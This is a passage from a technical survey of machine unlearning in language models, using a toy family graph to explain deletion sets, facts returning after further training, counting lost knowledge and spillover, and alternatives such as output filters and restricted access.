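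Deleting that fact would leave both Camila and Dora as candidates, unless the model can rederive it. One way is modus tollens: if the model also retains the facts that every parent on the board pays a school fee and that Dora pays none, it can infer that Dora isn't a parent. Modus tollens can only show that something is false, so it can't produce the target by itself, but it can supply the exclusions that elimination needs.

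The deletion algorithms can handle such cases if the operator writes the exclusions as ordinary triples, for example (Dora, is not the mother of, Wyatt), and adds rules for elimination and modus tollens. Adding a fact still never blocks a derivation, so BUILD and PRUNE work as before. The search is harder to fix because it would have to identify everyone else who could be Wyatt's mother and query the model about each of them, so the number of questions grows with every candidate.

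An outsider can also use the unlearned model's answers to eliminate candidates. If the model confidently answers "No" for every other woman in the family and "Unknown" only for Camila, the outsider can infer that Camila is the answer. Removing supporting facts doesn't prevent this. The operator would have to check that the model's answers about the target look like its answers about facts that were never in its training data.

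### Facts that return after further training

A model that passes every test at release may fail later, because developers often keep training models on new data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies this in knowledge graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. An embedding stores a list of numbers for each entity and each relation and uses them to score how likely a triple is. In TransE, a common type, each entity is a point and each relation an arrow, and a triple counts as likely if the arrow leads from the subject's point to near the object's.

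They removed 10% of the training facts with existing unlearning methods, then continued training on other true facts, some retained and some new. Many of the removed facts came back, even though none of them were in the further training data. This happens because the model represents each entity as a point, and all facts about that entity depend on the point's numbers. To remove the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt, an unlearning method moves the points for Camila and Wyatt, which also distorts other facts about them, such as who Camila's husband is. Further training repairs the fact about her husband by moving her point back, which also restores the removed fact about her child.

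Fazel and colleagues used the mean reciprocal rank to measure how well an embedding recovered the removed facts. For each removed fact, the embedding ranks the possible answers, and the fact scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. They compared each unlearned embedding with one retrained from scratch without the removed facts and then given the same further training. The retrained embedding also recovered some removed facts, since it could infer them from the rest of the graph, so they counted only the recovery beyond that level.

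On FB15k-237, a graph of about 14,500 entities, the excess for GraphDPO with TransE was 76% of the drop in rank score that retraining had achieved. For ZeroFisher, another method, it was 129%. These figures come from the most damaging of 48 training configurations, at the point of greatest recovery. The paper's own method, KAU, reduced the excess to 37.5%. It predicts how further training will move the points and pushes each fact far enough that it should stay forgotten after the move. On a larger graph, CoDEx-L, the excess was 31% for GraphDPO and 13% for KAU.

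Subtracting the recovery of the retrained embedding makes sense if the goal is to match retraining. For deep unlearning, it hides part of the problem, because a deletion set should prevent the fact from being inferred from retained facts. An operator who wants deep unlearning should use the total recovery.

Language models don't have a separate list of numbers for each person, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But Fazel and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same kind of return in language models, where facts also share parameters. Further training can also undo a deletion set more directly. If the operator removed the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier and a new article in the training data mentions it, the model again has the facts it needs to derive the target, even if the target itself stays suppressed. The operator therefore has to repeat the search and the tests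 after each update, and include facts that the model didn't hold when the deletion set was computed.

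## Counting the true knowledge that is lost

A model that has forgotten everything passes any test of whether someone can still infer the target fact, so an operator also has to count the true knowledge that unlearning removes. Deep unlearning causes three kinds of loss. The operator deletes some true supporting facts on purpose, no one can infer certain other true facts without them, and spillover destroys facts that nobody chose to delete. The usual measures cover only part of the spillover.

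### Three kinds of loss

Take the version of Camila's family that includes Wyatt's sister Nora. Suppose the model holds 20 facts, of which 12 give people's jobs and birthplaces and the other eight are these:

| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| k | (Camila, child, Wyatt), the target |
| A | (Wyatt, father, Xavier) |
| B | (Camila, husband, Xavier) |
| S | (Wyatt, sister, Nora) |
| N | (Nora, father, Xavier) |
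| H | (Xavier, brother, Hugo) |
| P | (Pia, uncle, Xavier) |
| L | (Leo, uncle, Xavier) |

The rules are that a husband's children are also his wife's, that siblings have the same mother, that a father's brother is an uncle, and that an uncle's wife is an aunt. These rules yield five more facts: Nora is Camila's child, Hugo is the uncle of Wyatt and Nora, and Camila is the aunt of Pia and Leo. Excluding the target, 24 true facts are available before unlearning, 19 stored and five inferred.

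The smallest deletion set is {k, B}, where k is the target fact and B is the marriage. Suppose the operator deletes this set, and the training also destroys H and the fact about Camila's job.

| Kind of loss | Facts lost | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted on purpose | Camila's marriage | 1 |
| No longer inferable without it | Nora is Camila's child; Camila is the aunt of Pia and of Leo | 3 |
| Spillover, stored facts | Xavier's brother; Camila's job | 2 |
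| Spillover, inferred facts | Hugo is the uncle of Wyatt and of Nora | 2 |

Removing one fact has cost eight others, a third of the 24.

In general, let U be a minimal deletion set and V all the facts missing after training, including U. The three losses are then

- deleted on purpose: U ∖ {k}
- no longer inferable: Ω(K, R) ∖ Ω(K ∖ U, R), without k and the facts in U
- spillover: Ω(K ∖ U, R) ∖ Ω(K ∖ V, R).

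No fact falls under two headings, because the model can never rederive a member of a minimal deletion set from the retained facts. If it could, the operator would not have needed to delete that member.

Some lost inferences shouldn't count as losses. A fallible rule can produce false conclusions, and if Nora's mother is really somebody else, the model is better off without the inference that Nora is Camila's child. Other inferences should disappear with the target. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts unlearning as a failure if a model that should have forgotten Tom Cruise's citizenship can still name the continent his country is in. To find such facts, a program can compute the closure of the original facts again without using the target as a premise. Any inferred fact missing from this second closure depends on the target, so the operator shouldn't count it as a loss.

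### What accuracy and Loc leave out

Accuracy in Eval-DU is measured only on stored facts outside the deletion set. In the example, 16 of 18 such facts survive, for an accuracy of 0.89. But only 16 of all 24 true facts, or 0.67, are still available. Accuracy is higher because it excludes the marriage and all five lost inferences.

The full benchmark has 700 facts. With a deletion set of 10, an accuracy of 0.8 means that the model has lost 138 of the other 690 facts. Accuracy doesn't count the 10 deleted facts, nine of which are true facts besides the target. For the methods that Wu and colleagues tested, these nine losses are few compared with the spillover. If training became precise enough to reach an accuracy of 0.99, spillover would destroy about seven facts, and the nine deliberate deletions would make up more than half of the stored facts lost.

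Loc, which Wang and colleagues use to measure local damage, leaves out even more, because it excludes all supporting facts, including those the deletion set was chosen to spare. In Camila's family, it could cover only H, P, L and the 12 facts about jobs and birthplaces. If the spillover had destroyed S and N instead of H and Camila's job, Loc would be a perfect 1.

This gap matters because the method is meant to spare supporting facts. On Qwen3.5-27B, the minimum cuts left 380 of 516 supporting facts out of the forget set, but Loc tests whether those facts survived only if they happen to be in the sample for another target. The forgetting score, UES, can even rise if training destroys them, since it gives credit for every broken path. The locality score in *GONE* doesn't test them either, because it covers only distant facts.

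### Choosing among minimal deletion sets

An operator can compute the first two losses before training and use them to choose among the minimal sets that the sampling algorithm finds. Camila's family has three such sets. To compare them, suppose the search also accepts weakly held facts, and the model's confidence is 0.95 in B, 0.9 in S, 0.45 in A and 0.4 in N.

| Deleted besides the target | Number of facts | Total confidence | True inferences lost | Whose record they are on |
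|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 3 | Camila's |
| A and S | 2 | 1.35 | 1 | Wyatt's |
| A and N | 2 | 0.85 | 3 | Wyatt's and Nora's |

An operator who wants the fewest deletions would choose B. The number of deletions is the easiest criterion to apply, and a smaller forget set usually causes less spillover. When Yang and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of their questions about famous people, accuracy on separate test questions fell from 85.3% to 77.8% on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. When they unlearned 10%, accuracy fell to 28.0%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three options.

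DUMIC's criterion, the lowest total confidence, selects A and N for deletion. This keeps the facts that the model is most likely to get right, regardless of how useful they are.

Deleting A and S removes the fewest true facts besides the target. It removes three, two stored and one inferred, while deleting B removes four and deleting A and N removes five. Counting these losses takes only one extra closure computation per candidate set. If some facts matter more than others, the operator can weight them, for example by how often users ask about them.

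The last column matters most for privacy requests. If Camila asked for the deletion, B removes a fact from her own record, while the other sets remove Wyatt's father from Wyatt's record, though Wyatt may not have asked for anything. If Wyatt made the request, A and S are the natural choice. No set affects only one person, since the marriage is also a fact about Xavier.

For a privacy request, it seems reasonable to first rule out deletion sets that mainly affect people who had no part in the request, then choose the remaining set with the smallest total loss of true facts. For hazardous knowledge, it hardly matters whom the facts belong to. Other uses of the supporting facts matter a great deal, because these facts are often ordinary science.

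### How far spillover reaches

Spillover is harder to foresee because it depends on how the model stores its knowledge. Research on it grew partly out of model editing, which changes a fact instead of removing it. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "ripple effect" to a 2023 paper by Cohen and colleagues, who tested whether related facts stayed consistent after an edit. A model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for example, should also say that he is Lily-Rose Depp's sibling. Rinberg and colleagues use the term for any unintended change to related knowledge, and they separate unavoidable ripples from incidental ones. Unavoidable ripples, the only kind that corresponds to a deletion set, occur because a model could otherwise rebuild the removed knowledge from harmless pieces. The incidental kind occurs because two subjects often appear together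 in the training texts.

To measure how damage spreads, researchers started from 584 topics in a test of hazardous biology knowledge. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them, which gave 352,961 different questions. They then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Every method did the most damage close to the target. Accuracy recovered with distance for nearly all of them, but TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. The pattern depended much more on the method than on the model. For example, ELM produced almost the same curve of accuracy against distance on models from four families.

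Unlearning can damage a wide range of other knowledge even when it doesn't fully remove its target. The models did much better on questions about closely related topics than on the original test questions, which suggests that the training suppressed answers to those test questions more than knowledge of the subject.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, also found that accuracy fell less on passages less closely related to the forgotten ones. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, spread over ten subjects, and unlearned each set separately. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on questions about the forgotten passages fell by 9.3 percentage points, from 61.4% to 52.1%. It fell by 3.6 points for other passages on the same subject and by 2.9 points for passages on different subjects.

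The 2.9-point fall is easy to underrate because a model contains far more knowledge about other subjects than about the target. With one question per forgotten passage, a fall of 9.3 points means about five fewer correct answers. On 10,000 questions about other subjects, a fall of 2.9 points means 290 fewer. An operator who reports only percentages would miss that most of the lost knowledge is unrelated to the request.

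Besides the distance between subjects, it matters whether two facts share an answer. Yang and colleagues also tested facts that have the same answer as the target but are otherwise unrelated to it. For example, after a model unlearns that Tom Cruise is a US citizen, it should still know that Andy Warhol was one. Their benchmark has 664 base questions about 200 famous people and 4,671 same-answer questions. They unlearned 5% of the base questions and stopped once accuracy on those had fallen to chance. On Gemma-2 2B, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the same-answer questions from 79.6% to 37.2%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With added training on a retain set, accuracy fell only to 66.5%.

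This kind of spillover is a particular danger for deletion sets because the facts in a derivation usually share people or places. Training the model not to name Xavier as Wyatt's father may also make it less likely to name him as Camila's husband or Nora's father. If so, the spillover affects supporting facts that the operator meant to keep, and Loc doesn't cover those facts.

Yang and colleagues' own method, KLUE, tries to prevent this by changing only 5% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer to a target question, then subtracts a multiple of the neuron's average contribution when the same answer follows unrelated questions. This rules out neurons that favour "USA" whatever the question. KLUE kept same-answer accuracy at 74.7% on Gemma-2 2B, but on Llama-3.2 3B the accuracy fell from 85.7% to 65.1%.

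General benchmarks can miss most of this damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from 50 harmful texts and had a language model write harmless questions about them. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on a retain set, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave answers of the lowest possible quality to 75.2% of these questions, compared with none before. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 0.535 to 0.516. The share was 31.7% with a version of NPO that also trains on a retain set. Ko and colleagues asked for free-text answers, so their test also detects models that can still pick the right multiple-choice option but can no longer write a sensible reply.

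They also trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model fails. In one case, 98.7% of the questions it found got the lowest score. But the search kept only questions that had already produced a nonsensical answer, so this figure shows that such gaps exist but doesn't measure how common they are. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also take images, where gaps can arise from particular combinations of image and text.

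The gaps were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues added some of the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. Over three rounds, the share of keyword questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%, and the search kept finding new gaps. Training the unlearned model directly on the failed questions restored those answers, but in one version 90% of its answers to the harmful questions were harmful again. So an operator can't assume that adding the spared supporting facts to the retain set will protect them without side effects.

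Part of this loss comes from how the model stores different subjects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compared six models that differed in how much internal structure the knowledge to forget shared with the knowledge to keep. For the same amount of forgetting, the model with the least sharing lost about four times less retained knowledge under two unlearning methods and 1.3 times less under a third. All six models had the same data and unlearning methods, so this is strong evidence that shared structure causes some of this loss. Developers could use this finding when they train a model, but it offers little help to an operator who already has one.

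Such an operator may still be able to predict the damage. Su and colleagues fitted statistical models to predict it from features of the texts, such as how similar the forget set is to the texts being checked. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best of these explained 82% of the variation in relative damage when tested on subjects left out of the fitting, and 71% on a final held-out subject. An operator could use such forecasts to compare candidate deletion sets before training. However, they were made for sets of 50 passages, and nobody has shown that they work for sets of three facts.

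### An account that an operator could report

A full account of one request would list:

- every supporting fact deleted on purpose, whose record it is on, and whether the training actually removed it;
- the true facts that no longer follow once the deletion set is gone, with the number of inference steps considered;
- the spillover among the supporting facts that the operator meant to keep;
- the spillover among other facts about the same people, facts that share an answer with a deleted fact, and unrelated facts, with a separate figure for each group.

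For the last two entries, the operator should ask only about facts that the model got right beforehand, using both free-text and multiple-choice questions. The operator should report each figure with the number of questions and an estimate of how many facts the group contains.

For Camila's family, the account would list one supporting fact that the operator deleted, three inferences lost as a result, and two of the 18 other stored facts and two more inferences lost to spillover. Neither of the stored facts lost to spillover is a supporting fact, so A, S and N are intact.

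Nobody can list everything that a real model knows, so spillover figures must come from samples. If an operator tests 300 randomly chosen facts and finds no loss, the true loss rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, or 100 facts in a group of 10,000. When one round of training handles many requests, the operator should compute the losses for the combined deletion set, because two requests may share a deleted fact, and a conclusion may survive either deletion alone but not both.

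### When the price is too high

When every deletion set would remove too much true knowledge, the operator can delete only the target and accept that someone may infer it. This makes sense when the main harm comes from the model stating the fact to people who weren't looking for it, or when the supporting facts are easy to find elsewhere. It is a poor choice when someone has a strong motive to find the target, since that person can infer it by asking only a few extra questions.

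A person whose private life a model reveals is no better off if the model worked it out from other facts. So a fact may need to be removed even if any informed reasoner could infer it. The opposite view fits the standard in *RESTOR* (2024), by which an unlearned model should know what it would have known if the unwanted data had never existed. That standard is sensible for undoing the influence of bad data, but it does not protect privacy when the model can infer the private facts.

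Another option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs with a separate program that blocks answers revealing the target. This destroys no knowledge, and the operator can correct mistakes immediately. A filter can also cover material the model gets from search tools or stored conversations, whereas unlearning changes only the model. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of a model alone can't establish that information is gone from a system with such external sources.

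A filter could even block combinations. It might let a user learn who Camila's husband is or who Wyatt's father is, but not both, so that each fact stays available to people who need only one. A user with two accounts, or two users who compare answers, could get around this. The filter also needs some record of the target to recognise it, which is hard to reconcile with a request for erasure. And it offers no protection if outsiders can download the model and run it without the filter. Training the model to refuse has a similar weakness because, as Rinberg and colleagues note, it doesn't remove the underlying capability.

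For hazardous knowledge, the operator can instead restrict access, giving the full model only to vetted users and a version with more knowledge removed to everyone else. A vetted vaccine researcher would then keep the ordinary virology that a wide deletion might destroy. The operator has to pay for the vetting and protect the full model from theft, and will turn away some people with good reasons for access. Restricted access protects someone like Camila less, because vetted users could still look up her child.
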